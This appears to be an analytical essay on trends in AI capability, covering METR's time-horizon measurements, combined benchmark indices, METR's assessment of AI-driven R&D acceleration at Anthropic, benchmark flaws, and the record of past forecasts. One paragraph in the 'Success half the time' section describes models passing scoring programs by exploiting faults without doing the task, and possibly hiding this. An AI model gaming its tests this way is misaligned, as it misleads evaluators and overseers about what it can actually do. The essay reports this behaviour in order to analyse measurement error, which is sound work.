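
The doubling time in the first row is nearly the same in both columns, partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and used their old values in both. In the other rows, the starting year affects the doubling time even more than the suite does. With a doubling time of 196 days, task length grows by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At 131 days the factor is about 6.9, and at 89 days it is about 17.

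Estimates for short periods are fragile because they depend on very few models. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time on the original suite was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He had thought it plausible that much larger reinforcement learning runs would produce an eight-hour horizon by then, but he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before. Five months later, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the whole period since 2024. The new tasks explain some of that change, since the estimate on the original suite was 109 days. Models released after he wrote, such as Claude Opus 4.5, probably explain much of the rest.

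METR also changed its harness in January. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's time horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. Only GPT-4o and o3 had average scores that differed between the harnesses by more than chance would explain, and both scored higher on the old one. METR attributes most of the revision to the new tasks and to random variation between runs.

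On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its use of regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. An overly strong penalty makes the curve of success rate against task length too flat. If a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to a 50% success rate at a greater length, which overstates the horizon. The same error understates the horizon of a weak model that fails most of them. This kind of error can therefore steepen the trend as well as raise the latest point.

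By then the suite was almost too easy to measure the models. To find where success falls to 50%, METR needs tasks on which a model usually fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. The interval for its estimated time horizon runs from 5 to 66 hours, which equals about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. Lee reports that David Rein of METR publicly warned that the estimate was very noisy. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent speed-up of early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

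In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR had not measured some prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the series is an incomplete record of the frontier.

### The new suite of November 2026

To address this problem, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's TH2 suite on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in TH1.1. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that on TH2 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

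A doubling every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is tenfold growth a year. This is slower than the 89 days METR reported in January, but it doesn't show that progress has slowed, because METR calculated the January figure on different tasks and before the March correction, which lowered the newest points on the line. METR's original chart, in its March 2025 paper, showed a doubling every seven months, not every four as some press reports say. Estimates near four months came later.

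The reported time horizon is consistent with the reported growth rate. The horizon rose from 3.6 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 40 hours, or one work week, for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 3.5 doublings in 13 months, or one every 3.7 months. This is only a rough check because the two horizons come from different task suites, but it makes it less likely that the fast growth of early 2026 was just noise at the upper end of TH1.1.

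The results for the longest tasks have a new weakness, however. Most of the human times in TH2 are estimates, according to Faisal. Timing people on such tasks is slow and expensive. Two attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialists' work, even if every attempt succeeded. The new suite separates the strongest models better than TH1.1 did, but its measurements in hours depend more on estimates.

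METR also tested judgement, using tasks relevant to automating AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluation designs useful, but also that Claude Opus 5.5 reached a grade that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can meet a minimum standard and still not be worth using, but the press accounts do not explain where the bar was. The evidence that models improved over the year is therefore better than the evidence that they are close to doing this work.

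These grades cannot be converted into a doubling time, because a move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" does not correspond to a number of hours, and METR has only a few such tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work of this kind to remain hard to establish. The horizon of a working week thus describes tasks that a program can score, and does not show whether judgement has improved at the same rate, or at all.

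### From a horizon to a date

In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. To reach tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours, the 50% horizon would have to double log₂(167/16) = 3.4 times, and the 80% horizon would have to double log₂(167/3.1) = 5.8 times.

| Success rate | Doublings needed | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
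|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.4 | 12 months (May 2027) | 24 months (May 2028) |
| 80% | 5.8 | 21 months (early 2028) | 40 months (autumn 2029) |

The four dates span more than two years, even though they all come from two doubling times published by METR and its measurements of a single model. Someone who says "the trend" puts month-long tasks in 2027 has chosen both the lower success rate and the shorter doubling time.

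The faster rate is better supported for forecasts of a year or two, because the seven-month figure includes models from as early as 2019. Doubling every 3.6 months would have raised the 50% horizon to 35 hours by September 2026, four months after the starting date, while doubling every seven months would have raised it to 24 hours. The working week reported for GPT-6 Astra is closer to the faster forecast. But TH1.1 could not measure beyond 16 hours, so the true starting point may have been higher and the growth slower.

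More data will not settle which success rate to require. A company may accept 50% if it can easily check the result, but may need far more than 80% if it can't.

### Errors in the human times

The weakest part of the measurement is the data on how long tasks take people. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of TH1.1's tasks lack a valid measured time, often because too few people succeeded, so METR used an expert's estimate instead. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

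In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to include uncertainty in the human completion times, which made the intervals around the horizons 14% wider. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An increase is expected, because someone who gives up after three hours has shown that the task takes them longer than that, and METR's average leaves this information out.

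The horizons changed much more, by a factor of 2.3 up or down, when all the human times were assumed to be off in the same direction by as much as individual people typically differ. Witkin objects that METR's human testers are a very small and biased sample drawn from its own peers, and this calculation suggests how much that could matter. Unusually slow testers would make the horizons too long, and unusually fast ones would make them too short.

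However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error of the same proportion at every task length doesn't change the slope of the trend, and when the length doubles every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 corresponds to only about four months of progress.

The slope of the trend changes if the error in the recorded times depends on the length of the task. Suppose the recorded times are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks recorded at 32 hours really take 16. A rise from 1 to 32 hours then looks like five doublings but is only four, and an apparent doubling time of 3.6 months is really 4.5. The error could also make growth look too slow. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and real growth has been faster than the chart shows. This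 possibility matters more for TH2, where estimates have replaced most of the timings.

METR's formula assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, which might not be true even if the times were measured perfectly. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in the formula with a flexible curve shared by all the models, fitted it to part of the data, and found that it predicted success on the rest better than the straight line did.

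Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so a model needs only a small improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement.

Leading models crossed the flat stretch between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1, which reached about 40 minutes in December 2024. Part of the rapid growth in those years may therefore come from this quirk of the tasks, but the growth since then cannot, because the relation is nearly linear above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they find human time a good guide to difficulty overall.

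### Success half the time

Gary Marcus rightly objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar, since few employers would keep an accountant who got half the accounts wrong. METR replies that the length of tasks AI can complete has grown at similar rates whether measured at 50% or 80% success, and that it expects the same at higher success rates.

Nguyen and Fithian's work gives some support to this reply. METR originally fitted a separate β for each model, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared β predicts held-out results better on almost every measure they tried. With a shared β, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two must double at the same rate, and a stricter standard delays each milestone by a fixed time.

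With the β of 0.57 calculated for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is 2.5 doublings behind the 50% horizon, or about nine months at 3.6 months per doubling. The 99% horizon would be about eight doublings behind, or nearly two and a half years. GPT-5's 99% horizon would have been around half a minute, though this estimate is extrapolated well beyond the data. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could spoil the result. If the scoring program is wrong on one task in a hundred, a perfect model scores only 99%.

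A model with a 50% success rate may fail some tasks however many times it tries. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its time horizon on the original suite, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, it would complete about 50% of all the tasks with one attempt at each, but at most about 67% with repeated attempts. Users therefore benefit from knowing which kinds of task a model can do, which they can't learn from a single time horizon.

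The success rate also depends on what METR counts as success. Models sometimes satisfy the scoring program without doing the task, for example by exploiting a fault in the program. Suppose a model honestly completes half of the eight-hour tasks and cheats on another 10%. METR usually corrects such runs, which would give the model a horizon of eight hours. If the cheating went undetected and raised the odds of success equally at every task length, the horizon would be 13 hours with the same β. The difference equals two to three months of progress. If newer models cheat more or hide it better, a fixed detection method will also make the estimated slope too steep.

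### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR can score thousands of runs only because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Witkin thinks the tasks are so unrealistic that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. No task involves cooperating or competing with others, few require a model to economise on a scarce resource, and in very few does a single mistake have serious consequences.

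Lee makes a similar argument about office work. Real tasks depend on other tasks and other people, the goal may change halfway through, and colleagues may disagree at the end about whether the work is good.

METR accepts most of this. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do a professional's eight-hour day, because professionals know their projects and most of their work is less tidy. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's agents complete just under half of its two-to-four-hour research tasks. Naam argues from such company records that METR-based forecasts greatly overstate AI's ability in real research.

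Witkin's conclusion is still too strong. Software is a large industry, and models that can complete longer self-contained software tasks every few months are likely to affect it even if its employees' other duties are safe from automation. The chart also helps show how fast models are improving at work that a program can check, which is a narrower question than whether AI will replace workers.

METR compared time horizons across several domains and found similar exponential trends but very different levels. It expects horizons for all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so the same model might complete a task that takes a programmer a week but fail at one that takes someone in another job a few minutes.

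## Trends across many benchmarks combined, and whether progress has sped up

Time horizons are measured mostly on software tasks, so they cannot show by themselves whether AI in general is improving faster than before. Forecasters therefore also look at scores from many benchmarks, though a single benchmark rarely stays useful long enough to show whether progress has sped up.

### How quickly hard benchmarks ran out

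Researchers designed all four benchmarks in this table to be very difficult for the models of their day.

| Benchmark | Launch | Best score around launch | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | January 2025 | about 9% | 44.4%, Gemini 3.1 Pro without tools, February 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract visual puzzles) | March 2025 | single digits | 77.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026 |
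| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | about 5% | 97.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 (interactive puzzles) | March 2026 | 0.5% | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The first two rows stop in February 2026, and newer models have probably scored higher since. On FrontierMath, QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated after 14 months.

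The FrontierMath scores come from two versions of the test. The 5% was on the original 50 Tier 4 problems, and the 97.6% was on a corrected version with 43. Epoch AI released the corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of the problems across all of FrontierMath's tiers. If errors made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems impossible to get right, a score of 5% on the full set would be about 9% on the sound problems, so the correction explains very little of the rise.

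The harness makes a much bigger difference on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory of the game. On a chart that ran from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September, those 37 points would appear as part of six months of progress. The standard harness gives the fairer comparison, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30% with it in July.

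A benchmark can saturate quickly even if progress isn't accelerating, because a small gain in capability may raise its score a lot. Checking for acceleration requires a scale that can still measure progress after individual benchmarks saturate.

### The record of the combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, now covers three and a half years of frontier models. These are four of its values:

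| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

The first two models came out 21 months apart, and so did o1 and GPT-6 Astra. The index rose 16.5 points in the earlier period and 24.7 points in the later one, about 50% faster.

Epoch AI's own estimate of the speed-up is larger. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which used data up to December 2025, it found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before then, an increase of about 90%. The comparison of the two 21-month periods gives a smaller difference because the earlier period includes several months after April 2024. With data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year.

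The public index shows little sign of a second speed-up. It rose 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. That is one or two points a year above the trend, but one model's score is too uncertain for that difference to mean much.

### Epoch AI's test of eight curves

A curve that bends upwards nearly always fits past data at least as well as a straight line, because it has more freedom to follow the points. In April 2026, Epoch AI therefore judged curves by how well they predicted results left out of the fit.

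It used four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML. It tried eight curves on each. One was a straight line, one was a line that could change slope once, and one used separate lines for reasoning models and other models. The other five curved upwards, including a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

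To test the eight curves on the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted them to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve missed the scores of later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves, and repeated this to the end of the record. It had decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each cutoff.

Other trend shapes predicted better than a single straight line on three of the four measures. Across those three, the best predictor was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

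This is good evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about the cause. Over the same few months, developers also began to use more computing power when models answer questions and more reinforcement learning in training. Epoch AI says its label "reasoning" covers all these changes.

The test also gives the winning curve the benefit of hindsight. Someone working in early 2024 could not have drawn a separate line for reasoning models, because there were none to plot. The two lines describe the last speed-up well, but they do not help anyone predict another.

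Several of the upward-bending curves did nearly as well, and they give very different forecasts. If the pace went from 8 points a year to 15 in a single step, the natural forecast is 15 points a year from now on. If instead it climbed smoothly from 8 points a year in 2023 to 15 in 2025, a quadratic curve would put it at 22 in 2027. The pace between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra was roughly 16 points a year, which fits the single step better, though one year is a short test.

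WeirdML was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its results best. Models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for these conditions. If so, the acceleration is partly specific to the kinds of work developers have chosen to train for. However, the WeirdML data include only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could easily have gone unnoticed.

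The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, so they don't show whether AI progress has also sped up on work that is harder to grade.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best-known evidence for a second, more recent speed-up comes from a single company. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included around fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

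METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI, which adds benchmarks that are not public.

Reasoning models were already speeding up the field during the comparison period, March 2024 to October 2025, so METR is describing a further acceleration.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also ranges from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 under different assumptions about how the difficulty of test items is distributed. METR found that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

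Much also depends on a few recent models that outsiders cannot test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. METR's figure is higher than an earlier estimate of 1.7 in the documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae reports that this is because METR's figure includes new unreleased models. METR saw their scores but did not ask to try the models itself.

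Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, based partly on non-public evidence. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast, and its team was not unanimous.

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. The scores began to rise faster around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which is consistent with METR's guess. The interviews also suggest how AI might speed up progress. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI's help they now try many more ideas.

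Staff also said in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave the polls little weight. People voted with emoji reactions, and a researcher who sets up an experiment 12 times faster may still have to wait as long for the training run to finish. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

Anthropic removed most of METR's key evidence before publication. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. But he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster.

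Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Bot Mutiny notes some reasons for caution, all of which METR disclosed. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions.

Anthropic's statements have since moved towards METR's conclusion. The company set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In August it said publicly that the speed-up was below a factor of two. METR calculated 1.97 for one indicator using the company's private figures, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the threshold. Rodriguez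 reports in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that Anthropic has now said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

### Other explanations for Anthropic's speed-up

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the scores show more a jump than a lasting change of pace. As Rodriguez relates, he points out that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off gain. Suppose Anthropic's index used to rise 10 points a year and rose 19 in the past year. If 5 of those points were a one-off gain from the larger training run, the underlying pace was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old pace, which is also Ord's own estimate.

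According to Brinsa, the newest unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied to Ord that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, but the only part of its evidence that Anthropic had not redacted. That is a fair account of METR's reasoning, but outsiders still have only the test scores to examine.

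Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Ord also got 1.4, but from a different calculation. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #3*, Ramez Naam had made a similar argument in April. Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's on the ECI, and Mythos moved narrowly ahead. On this view, Mythos departed from Anthropic's trend but not from the industry's. Marcus used the same comparison to argue that Mythos was not far off trend.

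Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's own trend is still the right comparison. Whatever held earlier Claude models back on these tests should have held Mythos back too, so something must have changed. This is a good reason to believe that Anthropic sped up, but a poor reason to expect the whole industry to do so, because a company that is behind can catch up by adopting methods that others have already found.

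Another possible explanation for the gap between 1.9 and 1.4, according to METR, is that Anthropic trained its models less towards benchmarks than its rivals did. If so, the comparison with other developers understates Anthropic's real progress. Rodriguez reports that the economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to challenge METR's result using public data but ended up convinced by it.

Catching up can explain a company's fast growth only until it reaches the frontier. If Anthropic keeps up its new pace after that, its next models should raise the public ECI by clearly more than the recent 14 to 16 points a year. If the index stays on its recent trend after the unreleased models come out, catching up will look like the better explanation.

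The ratio of 1.9 depends on Anthropic's old pace as much as its new one, so an unusually slow starting pace would raise it, much as catching up would. METR lists this among its limitations, since Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been slow for reasons that no longer apply. If the new pace was the same in both of METR's calculations, the old pace across all developers was about a third faster than Anthropic's (1.9 / 1.4 ≈ 1.36).

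If progress has sped up, the most obvious explanation other than AI doing research is more spending. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. This growth gives the companies more money to spend on compute.

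METR is nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Growth at the old rate would only have sustained the old pace of progress. Ho and colleagues' estimates of the return on compute suggest that for compute alone to double the yearly gain in capability, its growth would have to rise from about 4.5-fold a year to about 120-fold, which would be hard to miss. METR's finding does not rule out Ord's explanation, because a single model can still be much larger than the one before it while compute grows at its usual long-run rate.

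Money also buys staff, data and experiments. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI became the main cause later. This is plausible, but most of the evidence for the shift isn't public.

METR's estimate could also be too low. Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which can hide gains at the top. Rodriguez notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster even as AI has begun to settle famous open problems. In its list of limitations, METR also warns that growth in the index has at times understated growth in practical effects (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

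Anthropic's progress has probably sped up, but it is much less certain that its pace has doubled. The index for the whole industry does not yet show a similar speedup.

### What else can raise a score

All these estimates treat benchmark scores as a measure of capability, but scores also depend on the quality of the test items, what developers train for, and how evaluators run the test.

The coding test SWE-bench Verified had some faults that lowered scores and others that raised them. OpenAI published an audit of it in February 2026, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

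The faulty problems make up at least 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as low as 84%, if none of its solutions to those problems happened to pass the faulty tests. A model that had memorized the published solutions could score higher without being a better programmer, so a rising score near the top of the scale may reflect better memory. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

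Faulty benchmark items lower the highest score a model can reach without having trained on the answers, so progress seems to stall too early. Leaked items make the trend too steep if each new model was trained on more of the test than the last. In a combined index, the two errors may partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

Developers can also raise scores without any leak by training models on the kinds of tasks that benchmarks contain. The models may really improve at those tasks, but the gains can still mislead anyone who treats the index as a measure of general ability. Naam attributes part of the problem to evaluators, who prefer tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong.

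Marcus argues that much of the recent improvement comes from tools such as code interpreters and harnesses, not from larger models. If he is right, the trend can still help predict how useful AI will be to an employer who has the same tools, but a forecaster who extends it by assuming that larger models caused it will be wrong about what drives progress.

Changes to the tests are a further problem for long trends. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones and ended up auditing the public evidence instead, as it stood on 12 August 2026. He describes a benchmark result as

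Y = h(θ; p, r, j) + ε

where θ is the model's ability, p the way evaluators prompt and equip it, r the resources it may use, j the method of scoring, and ε random error. The function h changes with each version of the test. A forecaster who plots Y over time and calls the result progress in θ is assuming that everything else stayed the same.

Costa tested this assumption on METR's change to TH1.1. Across seven models that METR had measured on both suites, each doubling of the time horizon on the old suite matched 1.21 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval of 1.02 to 1.39. This difference alone would account for most of the fall in METR's doubling time from 165 days to 131.

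Seven models are too few to measure such a change precisely. Costa calculates that detecting a 10% change in slope would take about 31 models measured on both suites, if the data were otherwise similar. So a new version of a test could make progress look 10% faster or slower without anyone being able to tell.

He ran a similar comparison with six models tested on both MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When he converted the scores to log odds, the gaps between models were about the same size on both tests, with a slope of 0.98. With percentages the slope was 1.31, so the gaps seemed larger on MMLU-Pro. An analyst who joined the two records would get a different trend depending on the scale.

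Public data are also sparse. Costa's audit covers 62 AI systems: 27 closed ones, whose developers do not publish the models, and 35 open-weight ones, which anyone can download. He found estimates of training compute for every open-weight system but for only 8 of the closed ones. METR had measured time horizons for 26 systems, all closed. Only 7 of the 62 had both figures, which is very little evidence for estimating how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

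The measurements also come from few sources. METR's time horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. A mistake in METR's tasks or method could affect all 52, so they are not independent confirmations. Costa chose his systems for a study of compute and capability and says they are not a complete census, so METR's share partly reflects the purpose of his study.

None of the closed 2026 systems in his sample has a public estimate of training compute. In its account of Anthropic, METR begins its case for AI as the main cause by ruling out faster growth in compute, so an outsider would want to check compute first. For now, only people with access to the company's records can do that.

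## How past forecasts of benchmark scores turned out

People outside AI companies can compare old forecasts with the scores that followed. Enough numerical forecasts about named benchmarks have now reached their target dates to show whether forecasters tend to predict scores that are too high or too low.

### The MATH surprise

In August 2021, Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of AI scores on four benchmarks. One was MATH, a test his group had built from mathematics contest problems, in which the model has to produce the answer itself. The others were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam; a test of recognising images altered to fool the system; and a test of recognising actions in video clips.

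The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate probabilities. They predicted the best score any system would reach by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. They chose their own methods, and such forecasters usually combine trends, similar past cases and expert opinion. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Outcome |
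|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Video clips (Something Something v2) | 73.0% | somewhat higher |
| Doctored images (adversarial CIFAR-10) | 70.4% | somewhat lower |

The best score on MATH in August 2021 was 6.9%. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected more than 50% by 2025, but AI reached that score three years early. Each forecaster gave a probability distribution, and the actual scores on both MATH and MMLU fell in the far tail of the combined distribution.

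The forecasts missed partly because the platform limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, one of the contestants, thought there was a 40% chance that his range for MMLU would have included the result without this limit, but he did not think his range for MATH would have. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. They put 50.3%, the score reached in 2022, at around the 75th percentile for 2026.

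The 50.3% came from a single model, Minerva, whose result appeared on the day the forecasts came due. Until then the record was about 7%, so a day earlier the 12.7% forecast would have been too high. The size of the miss was therefore partly luck, though the Samotsvety forecast, which was about 2026, would have looked poor either way. A commenter on Steinhardt's post sensibly concluded that when hardly anyone has tried a test, the forecast should cover a very wide range. On LAMBADA, an older language test, scores had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

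In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, which he later graded in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The MATH result, 69.6%, was at the 41st percentile of his MATH forecast, and the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of his MMLU forecast. The pooled forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result again fell far outside their range.

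He listed possible sources of improvement, such as larger models and better step-by-step reasoning, and estimated how much each would add. Most of these improvements happened, though he forgot that larger models usually also train on more data. He used the same approach to find a problem with Hypermind's forecast. Its median for MMLU in June 2023 was 72.5%, but he calculated that just combining two methods already published in 2022 would give 74.2%.

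A plain trend line would have failed here. In log odds, the MATH score rose by 2.6 units between August 2021 and June 2022, and another rise of that size would have put it at 93% in June 2023. Steinhardt's forecast was more accurate because he treated Minerva's jump as a one-off and considered what could come next.

The outcome depended on the contest's rules, which did not allow calculators. Soon after the deadline, a paper reported 84.3% on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. A chart that ignored the rule would have shown a score 15 points higher.

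### Superforecasters and specialists

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds. Some were specialists in AI, climate or weapons, and some were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record on other questions. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores their forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

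Four of them concerned AI's performance on tests: MATH, MMLU, a reading test called QuALITY, and the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
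| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by much more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the superforecasters' probabilities would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and multiplying the specialists' would give about 1 in 500. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so anyone who got that wrong would probably miss on all of them, which makes the misses closer to one large error than to four separate ones.

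Some of that error came from overlooking an existing result. Steinhardt notes that in the first round the superforecasters put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at only 55%, because they had not accounted for Minerva, which had already scored 50%. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament. The specialists may have looked better at first simply because they already knew about Minerva.

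The results on climate technology suggest another reason for the gap. Specialists in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the specialists' was $3.50. Both groups were also far too optimistic about machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, the specialists more so. The specialists' better AI forecasts therefore don't prove that they understood the trend better. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

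The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since set up a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, it asked them to predict the best AI score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% by the time FRI published the forecasts. The forecasts were of the highest score achieved to date, so the result for either date can't be below 33%.

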